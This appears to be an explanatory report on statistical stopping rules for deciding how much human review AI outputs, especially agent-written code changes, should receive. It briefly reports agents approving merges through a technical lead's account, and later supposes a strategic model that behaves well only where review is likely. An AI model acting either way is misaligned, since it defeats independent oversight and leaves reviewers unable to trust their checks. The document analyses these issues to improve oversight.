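# Adaptive Stopping Rules for Human Review of AI Outputs

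## What a stopping rule for human review decides

In human review of AI outputs, people judge what an AI system produced, such as an answer, a code change or a completed task. They can judge only a small share of these outputs, so whoever runs the review has to decide when to stop judging one output, or one model, and put the effort elsewhere. A stopping rule specifies, for every possible sequence of judgments so far, whether to collect another or stop. Such a rule is adaptive because the number of judgments depends on the results of earlier ones.

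Software teams meet the problem early because coding agents (AI systems that write and submit code changes with little supervision) work faster than people read. Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, merged 786 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) between 21 July and 16 October 2026. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) links 657 of them to agents. From 3 October, every merge into the main branch needed an approval from an account other than the author's. In the next two weeks, 263 changes met that requirement, about nineteen a day. For 71 of them, the only approval was submitted by an agent through the account of Manji, the technical lead, who cannot establish whether a person looked at the change. One of the two engineers behind the other approvals reported having agents draft the reviews and reading a good part of each change, though not every line.

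Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular public GitHub repositories. They found no recorded review on 61.4% of them and visible human participation on 15.9%. These figures understate human attention, because a maintainer who reads a change and merges it without comment leaves no record of the review. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, humans took part in similar shares of each, 30.1% and 30.8% respectively.

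Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, report a more reassuring trend. Among merged agent-written pull requests, the share without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' changes are better or worse reviewed than people's depending on whether that counts as independent review.

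AI agents drafted more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Anthropic (2026) merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that open pull requests at the open-source project Apache DataFusion rose from about 300 in summer to 500 by mid-October. Lamb adds that creating a change now takes much less effort than reviewing it.

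Few organisations have an explicit policy for this. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey, sponsored by an AI code review vendor, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

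Many teams add an AI judge, a model that scores outputs cheaply but imperfectly. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced one. Humans there still decide whether to approve each change, so someone has to choose how much human judgment each one gets.

### Judgments and errors

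An output is one thing an AI system produced that a person could judge. A judgment is one reviewer's verdict on one output, in the simplest case "good" or "bad". The verdict depends on the criterion, and changing the criterion can reverse the result. In September 2026 an outside developer, Kit Langton, set agents running OpenAI's Astra model to look for bugs in Effect, a programming library. Arnaldi reports in *Astra vs. The Boys* that 206 pull requests arrived in three days. Including one earlier submission, the maintainers merged 195 of 207, or 94.2%. Tim Smart, who merged 193 of them, said afterwards that he had to fix every one. Nearly all the outputs were therefore good if the criterion was "worth merging after repair", but by Smart's account hardly any were if it was "fit to merge as submitted".

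Reviewer error is a difference between a reviewer's verdict and the correct one under the criterion. A reviewer can miss a fault or object to sound work, sometimes by chance. For example, an engineer at Bashi AI found that a test that had passed the automated checks failed in three of five local runs. A colleague who ran it once could easily have seen it pass.

False clearance is a final decision to accept a bad output or model, and false alarm is a final decision to reject a good one. The final decision may rest on several judgments. The stopping rule links reviewers' errors to these final errors more strongly than it may appear. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer misses 20% of bad outputs and objects to 10% of good ones, and that reviewers err independently.

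| Rule | Average judgments per output | False clearance of a bad output | False alarm on a good output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment decides | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Three judgments, majority decides | 3 | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Stop once two judgments agree | 2.2 if good, 2.3 if bad | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Stop at the first approval, reject after three objections | 1.1 if good, 2.4 if bad | 48.8% | 0.1% |

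The first two rows show fixed-size reviews, in which the team sets the number of judgments in advance. Under the majority rule, a bad output passes if all three reviewers miss the fault (0.2³ = 0.8%) or exactly two do (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%). The rule in the third row reaches the same verdicts as the majority rule with about a quarter fewer judgments, because it skips the third judgment when the first two agree and the third could not change the result.

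The last row uses the same reviewers and at most the same three judgments, but approves almost half of all bad outputs (1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%). It resembles the ordinary habit of asking until somebody approves. The error rate of the process therefore depends on the stopping rule as well as on the reviewers' accuracy.

The false clearance rate, which is the share of bad outputs that reviewers clear, is often confused with the share of cleared outputs that are bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad and each output gets one judgment. If reviewers clear 20 of the bad outputs and 810 of the good ones, the false clearance rate is 20%, but only 2.4% of the 830 cleared outputs are bad. The second figure falls when the model improves, even if the reviewers are no more accurate.

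### A verdict on one output, or a statement about a model

A stopping rule needs a target, and people often confuse two of them. The first is a verdict on a single output, such as whether to accept a proposed change. Several reviewers judge the same output, and the rule determines when they have given enough verdicts. The second is a statement about a model, usually about its failure rate, which is the share of its outputs that are bad. For this target, reviewers judge many outputs, typically with one review per output.

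Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define the second target precisely in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*. Each output has a hidden label, and *p* is the share labelled positive, which here means "bad". The review must decide whether *p* equals *p*₀, a tolerable rate, or *p*₁, a higher and unacceptable one. Deciding for *p*₁ when *p*₀ is true is a false alarm about the model (a type-I error), and deciding for *p*₀ when *p*₁ is true is a false clearance (a type-II error). Ham and colleagues cap the probability of each error and look for the cheapest review that stays within the caps. They assume that a human judgment reveals the true label, so a second opinion on the same output adds no information and every new judgment should go to a fresh output.

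With fallible reviewers the two targets still pull apart. Let *m* be the share of bad outputs that reviewers miss and *f* the share of good outputs they object to. If each output gets one judgment, reviewers will call a share *q* of them bad, where

*q* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, and so *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

With the error rates above and a true failure rate of 10%, *q* is 17%, and the second formula converts it back to 10%. If a team has 300 judgments and uses each on a different output, its estimate of the failure rate has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 3.1 percentage points. If it instead judges 100 outputs three times each and takes the majority verdict, the standard error is 3.7 points, even though the individual verdicts are much better. Spreading judgments is therefore better for estimating the model's failure rate, while repeating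 them is better for deciding about particular changes because it cuts false clearance from 20% to 10.4%.

Meeting one target does not meet the other. Suppose a review showed that 2% of a model's code changes are bad. At 30,000 merges a day, that means 600 bad changes daily, and the review would not help identify them. Reviewers can also learn a lot about one change from ten careful readings, but almost nothing about the next change.

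### Three reasons to stop

A team may stop because the judgments it already has support the conclusion within the error limits it set. It may also stop because the next judgment is expected to reduce loss by less than it costs to make. That reduction is smaller when mistakes are easy to repair or when one more judgment is unlikely to change the decision. Or the team may stop because it has used up its budget of money, hours or patience.

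The second reason can justify stopping before the first judgment. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that began with three engineers and merged roughly 1,500 agent-written pull requests in five months, with human review optional. Lopopolo argues that with so much code arriving and so little human attention available, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where throughput is low. This reasoning is sensible for an internal product in testing, but it provides no estimate of how many of the 1,500 changes were bad.

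The bug hunt at Effect ran into two of the three reasons for stopping within two days. The first was an exhausted budget. On 3 September the maintainers used up their quota of machines for running automated tests, and pull requests piled up. The queue began to move again about half an hour later, after a sponsor supplied more machines, so the halt was unrelated to the state of the code. On 4 September Smart asked Langton to stop because the findings had become "exotic" and concerned edge cases in internal tooling. Smart was judging the value of further work, and probably judged it well, since each further fix took a maintainer's time and helped few users.

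Neither halt justified claiming that Effect was free of serious bugs, and the maintainers did not claim this. A search can stop finding bugs because of the searcher's limits, even when bugs remain, and the maintainers had a recent reason to be cautious about this. One of them had remarked that other models had stopped finding bugs in the library before Langton's agents started. About two hundred more pull requests then arrived.

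Stopping on the evidence requires a definite claim and an error limit. Say a team wants to assert that fewer than 10% of an agent's changes are bad, and accepts a 5% risk of asserting this when it is false. It draws changes at random, has accurate reviewers judge them, and makes the assertion only if the first 29 are all good. An agent with a 10% failure rate would pass with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, and a worse agent would pass less often. Suppose the team instead stops after ten good changes, because the reviewers have other work or because bad changes are easy to undo. The agent with a 10% failure rate would get this far with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Stopping may still be the right decision, but the team can't yet assert that fewer than 10% of the changes are bad at the 5% risk it accepted.

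A test can still be valid when the budget runs out if the team has planned for it. The procedure that Ham and colleagues propose stops when the accumulated evidence crosses a boundary, as in the sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. It also specifies in advance a fallback test to use if the pool of outputs runs out first, and the error limits hold either way. A team cannot simply stop when the money is gone and treat the absence of failures since the last one as proof.

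### Four assumptions behind the arithmetic

The calculations so far lean on four assumptions, and real review strains all of them.

The table's false clearance rate of 10.4% assumes that the three reviewers err independently. If they all overlook the same faults, three judgments are no better than one, and the rate goes back up to 20%. Reviewers are likely to share errors when they rely on the same AI tools. Manji notes that a person who validates an agent's findings may also miss whatever the agent missed.

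The correction formula above assumes that the team knows how accurate its reviewers are, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose reviewers object to 5% of good outputs, but the team believes they object to 10%. If a model's outputs draw objections 17% of the time, its actual failure rate is 16%, but the team will report 10%. Reviewer accuracy is also hard to observe, because approval counts and timestamps do not show how closely anyone read the outputs.

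The team samples outputs at random from the population it wants to describe, because a sample chosen another way can misrepresent that population. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review on 61.4% of agents' pull requests across all the popular repositories they studied, but on only 28.9% in the subset that also contained human-written pull requests. An estimate from the subset alone would have been less than half the share in the wider set. Reviewers introduce the same kind of distortion when they pick changes that look risky or short ones that are quick to read.

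The arithmetic relies on the assumption that an output is equally likely to be bad whether or not a person will review it. A strategic model, whose behaviour depends on how likely review is, violates this assumption, whether the dependence comes from planning or from training. If reviewers then judge a long run of outputs to be good, that is evidence only about the outputs people were likely to read, and the failure rate among the others could be anything.

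## When one output has been judged enough

A team can judge a single output by asking reviewers one at a time. After each reviewer's vote, the team can clear the output, reject it or ask another reviewer. The calculations below again assume that reviewers err independently.

### Wald's test

The classic rule for deciding when to stop reviewing an output is the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. It tracks one number, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the votes so far are if the output is bad than if it is good.

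1. It chooses a limit α on false alarms and a limit β on false clearances.
2. It starts the likelihood ratio at 1. After each vote, it multiplies the ratio by the probability of that vote for a bad output, divided by its probability for a good one.
3. It rejects the output once the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, clears it once the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), and asks another reviewer as long as the ratio lies in between.

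The upper threshold limits false alarms because every sequence of votes that ends in rejection must be at least (1 − β)/α times as probable for a bad output as for a good one. The total chance of rejecting a bad output is therefore at least that many times the chance of rejecting a good one. Since no chance exceeds 1, the false alarm rate is at most α/(1 − β). With both limits at 5%, this bound is 5.3%, slightly above the target. A team that wants a strict guarantee can use 1/α and β as its thresholds instead. The same argument in reverse limits the false clearance rate.

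Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time on good and bad outputs alike, and both error limits are 5%. The thresholds are then 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 1/19. Each "bad" vote multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "good" vote divides it by 4, so opposite votes cancel and only the lead matters. A two-vote lead for "bad" gives a ratio of 16, just short of 19, and a three-vote lead gives 64. The same holds in reverse for "good", so review stops when either side is three votes ahead.

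This rule errs less often than the team asked because the ratio jumps from 16 to 64, passing 19. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, derives exact results for votes that always change the ratio by the same factor. The error rate is 1/(1 + 64), or 1.5%. By Wald's identity, the expected final lead equals the expected number of votes times the average gain per vote. Each vote adds an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the correct side's lead. The expected final lead is 3 × (64/65 − 1/65) = 2.91, so the rule takes 2.91/0.6 = 4.8 votes on average.

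A fixed-size majority vote needs 11 votes to do as well as the sequential rule, since it errs 2.0% of the time with 9 votes and 1.2% with 11. The sequential rule saves votes because 52% of outputs get three identical votes at the start. But it has no maximum number of votes, and about one output in 40 takes more than 11.

Reviewers often have different error rates on good and bad outputs, so an approval and an objection carry different weights. If reviewers miss 20% of bad outputs and object to 10% of good ones, an objection multiplies the ratio by 8, while an approval divides it by 4.5. Two approvals in a row clear an output, but if one of the first two votes is an objection, the output needs at least four approvals in total.

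Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest votes on average of any test with error rates at least as low. This holds for both good and bad outputs, so another test cannot use fewer votes on good outputs by using more on bad ones unless it also makes more errors. The theorem covers the average number of votes, not the maximum, and it assumes that the team knows how accurate its reviewers are on the output in question.

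### Hard outputs

In practice, reviewers' accuracy varies from one output to the next. A reviewer may easily spot a missing file but do little better than chance on a subtle concurrency bug. The table applies the lead-of-three rule to outputs of different difficulty. Its last two columns show what a team would need to keep errors at or below 5% if it knew the difficulty in advance.

| Reviewers are right | Average votes, lead of three | Wrong verdicts, lead of three | Lead needed for 5% | Average votes at that lead |
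|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 3.3 | 0.01% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 1.5% | 3 | 4.8 |
| 65% | 7.3 | 13.5% | 5 | 15 |
| 55% | 8.8 | 35% | 15 | 136 |
| 50% | 9 | 50% | none is enough | no limit |

At 55% accuracy, the rule takes 8.8 votes on average and errs 35% of the time. It collects more votes on the hard output, but far too few, because it treats a lead of three as 64-to-1 evidence when the actual odds are (0.55/0.45)³, or 1.8 to 1. The final tally doesn't reveal the mistake, since a 3–0 vote looks the same on an easy output and a hard one.

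The last column grows quickly because small differences are harder to distinguish from noise. The gap is the probability of the most common answer minus that of the second most common. With two possible answers, reviewers who are right 55% of the time have a gap of 0.1. *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) shows that any stopping rule with a fixed limit on its worst-case error needs on the order of 1/gap² votes, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the votes needed.

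### What a prior changes

Wald's thresholds don't depend on how common bad outputs are. A team with a rate in mind can use it as the prior probability that an output is bad, before any votes. The team then multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio and stops when the odds reach at least 19 to 1 for either verdict, which means the probability that the verdict is wrong is at most 5%.

With even prior odds, this is the lead-of-three rule. If the team instead assumes that 10% of outputs are bad, the odds of "bad" start at 1 to 9. With the 80% reviewers, one "good" vote lowers them to 1 to 36, a 2.7% chance that the output is bad, so the team clears it after that vote. Rejecting an output now takes a lead of four. If the 10% assumption is right, the average number of votes falls from 4.8 to 1.9, and 2.7% of the cleared outputs are bad.

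But the false clearance rate is 25%, compared with 1.5% under the lead of three. The team has limited only the share of cleared outputs that are bad, mostly by trusting the prior. If the true rate of bad outputs is 30%, almost 10% of the outputs it clears are bad.

If the assumed rate of bad outputs is 5% or less, the prior odds already satisfy the limit, so the rule clears every output without a vote. All bad outputs then pass, and the team collects no judgments that could show that the assumed rate is too low.

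The same thing happens when a team weighs errors against the cost of votes. In *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing*, Li, Chen and colleagues look for the rule that minimises the probability of a wrong verdict plus *c* times the number of votes, where *c* is the cost of one vote relative to the cost of an error. If the prior probability of "bad" is below *c*, the best rule is to collect no votes, because even perfect review could lower the chance of an error by at most the prior, and a single vote would add *c*, which is larger. With *c* at 1/64, this happens at any assumed rate of bad outputs below 1.6%.

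A low prior is less of a problem if the team treats a false clearance as the worse mistake. In a 2017 draft of the paper, Li and colleagues give the two errors separate losses and find that the thresholds depend on these losses together with the prior. If the loss from clearing a bad output is nine times the loss from rejecting a good one, it exactly offsets a 10% prior, and the point of indifference is the same as it would be at even odds. Equal losses are therefore a poor default for code that handles payments, even if most of it is good.

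### Letting the votes reveal the difficulty

If a team does not know how hard an output is to judge, it can require a larger lead to stop as more votes come in. The best evidence for this approach comes from crowdsourcing, where companies pay many workers small sums to answer simple questions.

For *How Many Workers to Ask?*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014) collected 250,000 answers from 3,000 workers on UHRS, Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. The answers covered 2,700 questions across 20 types of task, many of them related to web search. Each question had at least 50 answers, so they could measure its gap directly. The gaps were spread almost evenly over a wide range, so a rule tuned to one difficulty would be wrong for most questions.

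Such a spread greatly affects the lead-of-three rule. If gaps range evenly from 0.05 to 1, the rule takes an average of 5.7 votes per output and gets about 9% of outputs wrong. More than three quarters of these errors fall on the hardest quarter.

Microsoft's questions were much simpler than reviewing a code change, and the "correct" answer was the majority answer. The study therefore measures how quickly a rule reaches the majority answer, even if that answer is wrong.

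For workers it cannot tell apart, the study proposes stopping after *t* votes if

|votes for A − votes for B| ≥ *C*√*t* − *εt*.

The rule uses a square root because chance alone produces leads that grow in proportion to √*t*. A larger *C* lowers the error rate but requires more votes. The term *εt* reduces the required lead by more with each vote, which lowers accuracy somewhat on questions with a gap below about *ε* but avoids collecting hundreds of votes on them. With *C* = 2 and *ε* = 0.2, three unanimous votes are enough. The required lead peaks at five after 25 votes, then shrinks to zero at 100. In general, the maximum number of votes is (*C*/*ε*)².

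Abraham and colleagues also prove that a version in which *C* grows slowly with *t* finds the most common answer with high probability whenever the gap is at least *ε*. This version does not need the size of the gap as an input.

In simulations with 100,000 questions, the adaptive rule beat fixed-size majority voting, and values of *ε* between 0.2 and 0.3 worked best. The researchers then tried it on a public dataset of 800 sentence pairs, in which ten workers had each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Majority voting with all ten answers was wrong on about 11% of the pairs. The adaptive rule came close to that error rate with about six answers per pair.

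The earlier *Bandit Survey Problem* paper tests a simpler rule that omits the *εt* term and stops when the lead exceeds *C*√*t*. In a simulation of 10,000 two-answer questions with gaps spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, the rule kept errors under 5% with fewer than eight workers per question on average. That error rate is an average over easy and hard questions, so the rate on the hard ones may have been higher than 5%.

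### Choosing whom to ask

In the UHRS data, a reviewer's skill mattered much more on hard questions than on easy ones. The researchers sorted workers into nine groups by error rate and questions into nine groups by difficulty. The worst workers' error rate was 4 percentage points higher than the best workers' on the easiest questions and 50 points higher on the hardest.

A good rule should therefore accept almost anyone's vote at first and rely more on good workers if the question turns out to be hard. The weighted rule does this by using the number of votes so far as a sign of difficulty. All workers start with a weight of 1. In one version, a good worker's weight rises by 10% each round and a poor worker's falls by 10%, so by the tenth vote a good worker counts about six times as much as a poor one. With these weights, the threshold becomes *C* times the square root of the sum of the squared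 weights, minus *ε* times the sum of the weights.

In simulations based on the UHRS error rates, weights that changed over time beat fixed weights, and fixed weights beat no weights. Changing the weights by anywhere from 5% to 20% per round gave similar results. Adaptive stopping mattered more than weighting, since the adaptive rule without weights still beat a fixed-size vote with weights. A team that has to choose between the two would gain more from adaptive stopping.

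The scores usually come from questions with known answers. The study also simulates a way of producing more such questions, in which the system always asks the worker with the highest index. The index is the worker's past rate of agreement with the final answers plus a bonus for having a short record. Compared with random assignment, this method cut the number of workers per question by 35% to 50% at the same error rate. The researchers warn of a loop in which highly rated workers give the same wrong answer, the system records it as correct, and their ratings rise further.

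Li and colleagues build the choice of reviewer into Wald's test. Their method, Ada-SPRT (for adaptive sequential probability ratio test), describes each worker by two accuracies, one for each true answer. It plans backwards from a maximum number of votes *T*. At *T* it must choose the more probable answer. One vote earlier, it compares the risk of stopping with the expected risk after asking each available worker, and so on back to the start. This produces a table of the best action for every combination of likelihood ratio and number of votes before any votes come in.

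Unlike Wald's thresholds, the two boundaries in this table move toward each other as the votes run out, and they meet at *T*. Waiting for strong evidence makes sense early on, but there is less to gain from it with one vote left. Wald's test minimises the average number of votes for both good and bad outputs, but generally no single plan can do this when the reviewers are also chosen, because the reviewer who is best at exposing a bad output may reveal little about a good one.

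Li and colleagues tested Ada-SPRT on the same 800 sentence pairs and on 108 bird photographs. Thirty-nine workers had assigned each photograph to one of two species. Experts provided the true answers.

| Dataset | Votes used | Accuracy | Accuracy with all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 3,438 of 8,000 (43%) | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Bird photographs | 1,253 of 4,212 (30%) | 85.7% | 89.1% |

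Most of these votes went into learning how good the workers were. The method took every available vote on the first quarter of the items in each dataset, which accounts for 2,000 of the 3,438 votes on sentence pairs and 1,053 of the 1,253 on birds. After this calibration, it needed only about two and a half votes per item. Such calibration adds little reviewing per output when a stable group of reviewers handles thousands of outputs, but a lot when reviewers change and there are only a few dozen outputs.

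The sentence pairs also show that knowing who cast each vote can improve accuracy. A simple majority of all ten votes was right about 89% of the time, while a model that accounted for each worker's accuracy was right 92.9% of the time using the same votes. Stopping early can't produce this gain, because it only reduces the number of votes.

### Planning around a maximum

A team that reviews thousands of outputs usually needs a cap on the votes for each one. Without a cap, some stopping rules might also never stop. Abraham and colleagues prove in the 2013 paper that a rule which treats both answers alike and errs at most 5% of the time at every gap, however small, has at least a 90% chance of never stopping on an evenly split question.

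In *CrowdScreen*, Parameswaran, Garcia-Molina and colleagues design rules that cap the number of votes per item from the outset. They represent each rule as a grid with "no" votes on one axis and "yes" votes on the other. Each point is marked "pass", "fail" or "ask again", and an item moves one step with each vote until it reaches a verdict. An algorithm takes the share of items that should pass, the two reviewer error rates and the cap, and searches for the grid that needs the fewest votes on average while keeping errors within a limit.

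In one of their examples, 60% of items should pass, reviewers wrongly pass 20% of the unsuitable items and wrongly fail 25% of the suitable ones, and the error limit is 5%. With a cap of 14 questions per item, the best of their fixed grids needs an average of about 3.85. Grids that stop at a set number of "yes" or "no" votes, such as four of either, need about 5.6. Raising the cap lowers the best grid's average, because letting a few items take many questions allows the rule to stop sooner on others. No grid in this example meets the error limit with a cap below eight.

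The 5% error limit applies across all items, so the error rate for some items can be higher. In an example from the paper, half the items should pass, and reviewers wrongly pass 20% of unsuitable items and wrongly fail 10% of suitable ones. If the team collects two votes per item before deciding, its overall error rate is 11.5%. It errs about 5% of the time after two "yes" votes, but 36% of the time after a split vote, which happens for a quarter of the items.

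Parameswaran and colleagues consider it reasonable to decide even after a 10–10 split when choosing photographs for a shopping site. When checking for diseases or defective cars, they suggest limiting the error at every stopping point. This requires more questions, and if the number of questions is capped, there may be no rule that meets the limit.

These grids are reliable only if their inputs are accurate. The algorithm assumes that all reviewers are equally accurate and all items are equally hard, which the UHRS data contradict. A follow-up, *Optimal Crowd-Powered Rating and Filtering Algorithms* (2014), describes the existing solutions as too restrictive for real-world use. In *Filtering With the Crowd*, Groz, Levin and colleagues (2016) found that the original algorithms also scale poorly when a team wants high accuracy from unreliable reviewers, and offered a faster one. *Crowd-based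 Multi-Predicate Screening of Papers in Literature Reviews* (2018) uses a strategy that re-estimates the task's statistics as votes arrive, instead of fixing the inputs in advance.

### At the cap

When the votes run out without a clear result, a team can decide anyway, abstain, or pass the output to an expert. Ada-SPRT and the cheapest CrowdScreen grids decide anyway. The three options can be compared using the lead-of-three rule with a cap of seven votes, where an output still undecided at the cap has a 4–3 vote.

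| | Reviewers right 80% of the time | Reviewers right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average votes | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Outputs undecided at the cap | 11% | 41% |
| Wrong verdicts if the majority decides at the cap | 3.6% | 39% |
| Wrong verdicts if a perfect expert decides at the cap | 1.4% | 21% |

Deciding anyway is sensible when reviewers are good and mistakes do little harm. The overall error rate of 3.6% stays within the 5% limit, even though one in five verdicts at the cap is wrong.

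After an abstention, the output still gets either used or held back. If an unresolved code change stays unmerged, abstaining has the same effect as rejecting it. With the 80% reviewers, 12.4% of good changes would then be blocked, most of them because of a 4–3 vote. If unresolved changes are merged by default, the same share of bad changes gets through. A team that abstains should therefore choose its default according to which error does more harm, and count abstentions separately, because leaving them out understates the error rate.

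Whether an expert is worth the money depends on how many outputs are hard. Suppose one expert judgment costs as much as ten ordinary votes. On outputs where reviewers are right 80% of the time, the capped rule with an expert then costs as much as 5.5 votes per output. Continuing to vote without a cap until one side leads by three costs 4.8 and is almost as accurate. On the hard outputs, the expert raises the cost from 8.8 to 9.7 and lowers the error rate from 35% to 21%. The cap is reasonably good at selecting hard outputs for the expert. If a tenth of all outputs are hard, they make up 29% of those that reach the cap.

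Even with a perfect expert, 21% of the hard outputs get a wrong verdict, because that verdict takes a three-vote lead by chance within seven votes and the output never goes to the expert. Lowering the cap to five votes would send more of these outputs to the expert, but it wouldn't affect the 52% of ordinary outputs and the quarter of hard ones whose first three votes match. To catch errors among those, the team has to require a larger lead at the start or ask its strongest reviewers earlier.

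## When the next judgment is worth more on another output

The rules so far apply to each output separately, but outputs share the same reviewers. A third opinion on one code change can leave another change unread. A team can decide where the next judgment should go by comparing its value across outputs. This value is the expected reduction in loss, before subtracting the cost of the judgment.

Value differs from uncertainty. A judgment on an output can reduce the expected loss only if at least one possible verdict would change what the team does with it. If the team would block a code change whatever the reviewer said, another judgment on it is worth nothing, however unsure the team is. (The judgment might still teach the team something about the model, which this measure leaves out.)

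### Three outputs and one reviewer

Suppose releasing a bad output causes a loss of 100, blocking a good one causes a loss of 10, and reviewers are right 80% of the time. If *p* is the probability that an output is bad, the expected loss is 100*p* from releasing it and 10(1 − *p*) from blocking it. These are equal when *p* is 1/11, or about 9.1%, so the team blocks outputs with a higher *p* and releases those with a lower one.

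Output A is bad with probability 0.30, B with probability 0.10 and C with probability 0.01. Without review, the team would block A and B and release C.

Blocking B has an expected loss of 9. A reviewer would call B "good" with probability 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. That verdict would lower *p* to 2.7%, so the team would release B at an expected loss of 2.7. The reviewer would call B "bad" with probability 0.26. That verdict would raise *p* to 31%, so the team would block B at an expected loss of 6.9. The probability-weighted average of these two losses is 3.8, so the judgment is worth 9 − 3.8 = 5.2.

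For A, a "good" judgment lowers *p* from 30% to 9.7%, which is still just above the threshold, so the team blocks A either way and the judgment is worth 0. For C, a "bad" judgment raises *p* from 1% to 3.9%, and the team still releases C, so that judgment is also worth 0. The team should review B first, even though A is the most uncertain of the three. With these costs and reviewers, a single judgment has value only if *p* is between 2.4% and 28.6%. An output that is equally likely to be good or bad is well outside that range.

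A team that looks only one judgment ahead would now mistakenly stop reviewing A, because the next judgment is worth nothing alone. But two "good" judgments would lower *p* to 2.6%, and the team would release A. Planning for two judgments cuts A's expected loss from 7 to 3.72, so together they are worth 3.28. Two judgments on C are worth 0.24, because two "bad" ones would lead the team to block it.

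If the first reviewer calls A "bad", the team can skip the second judgment because it can't lead to A's release. The team therefore uses an average of 1.62 judgments on A instead of two.

| Output | Chance it is bad | Value of one judgment | Value of two | Cheapest useful plan | Loss removed per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 3.28 | Ask again only after "good" | 2.02 |
| B | 0.10 | 5.2 | 5.36 | Ask once | 5.2 |
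| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | Ask again only after "bad" | 0.20 |

After a reviewer has judged B, the next reviewer should judge A, whatever the verdict on B. This is because the best plan for continuing with B would remove 1.98 per judgment after a "bad" and 1.17 after a "good".

### The price of a judgment

The same comparison works for thousands of outputs if the team puts a price on judgments. Suppose it has a fixed number of judgments to spend. It charges itself a price λ for each one, in units of loss, and minimises the expected loss plus λ times the number of judgments. If the outputs are independent, this total is a sum with one term per output, so the team can plan each output separately. Let *L*(*p*) be the expected loss from deciding about an output now, and *G*(*p*) the lowest total the team can achieve for it from here on. Then

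*G*(*p*) = min{ *L*(*p*), λ + E[*G*(*p*′)] },

where *p*′ is the probability that the output is bad after the next judgment. The team stops when deciding now is at least as good as paying λ and continuing. In other words, review of an output ends when no further plan for it, however long, would remove more than λ of expected loss per judgment.

The team then sets λ so that the plans together use the whole budget on average. No other set of plans with the same average number of judgments has a lower expected loss. If one did, it would also have a lower total of expected loss plus λ times the expected number of judgments, but the chosen plans already minimise that total. The actual number of judgments may differ from the budget, but it is close enough when there are thousands of outputs.

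At a price of 3, the team judges B once and doesn't review A or C. At a price of 1.5, it reviews A until the "good" judgments lead by two or the "bad" ones lead by one, which takes 1.9 judgments on average. It reviews B until "good" leads by one or "bad" leads by two, which takes 1.5 judgments on average. The sequential test's thresholds therefore differ by output, and they depend on the losses, the prior and the price.

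Output C still gets no judgments at a price of 1.5. If the team plans at most two judgments ahead, C gets its first when the price falls to 0.20. If the team is willing to keep asking after a run of "bad" judgments, C gets its first at 0.44, so planning two judgments ahead is also not enough for some outputs.

Li and colleagues use the same kind of recursion in Ada-SPRT but fix the price of a judgment in advance. Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, argue that setting such a price "could be very subjective", because accuracy and money have different units. A fixed budget avoids this problem because it determines the price. The team still has to decide how much worse it is to release a bad output than to block a good one.

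The same approach is useful when exact planning is impossible. Hu and Frazier (2015), in *Bayes-Optimal Effort Allocation in Crowdsourcing*, consider workers who arrive at random times and take time to finish each task. With only four tasks, 20 workers and 1,000 time steps, an exact plan would have to cover more than 200 billion situations. They therefore drop the requirement that each arriving worker takes at most one task and penalize assignments instead. This splits the problem into one small problem per task and gives an upper bound on how well any plan could do. They also use the penalties to rank the tasks, and give the next worker the highest-ranked one. In their simulations, this ranking came close to the upper bound and beat the other methods they tried.

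Requiring a high minimum value for each judgment tends to rule out hard outputs. If reviewers are right only 55% of the time on B, one judgment there is worth 0.45 instead of 5.2. Hu and Frazier start from the same intuition that someone with a small budget should abandon the most difficult tasks and get the easy ones right, while someone with a large budget should assign more workers to the difficult tasks.

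### When the queue grows

If more outputs arrive and the number of reviewers stays the same, the value of using a judgment on another output rises. Suppose that each day 1,000 outputs like A, 1,000 like B and 1,000 like C arrive, and reviewers can make about 3,430 judgments. That is just enough for the plans that set this value at 1.5.

If the number of outputs doubles, the price rises to 2.02. Each B then gets one judgment, and the remaining judgments cover only 37% of the As. If the number quadruples, the price rises to 5.2. Reviewers then can't read every B, and the team blocks every A unread. The team released 76% of the good As at a price of 1.5 and now releases none, so its false alarm rate has risen sharply although its reviewers are as accurate as before.

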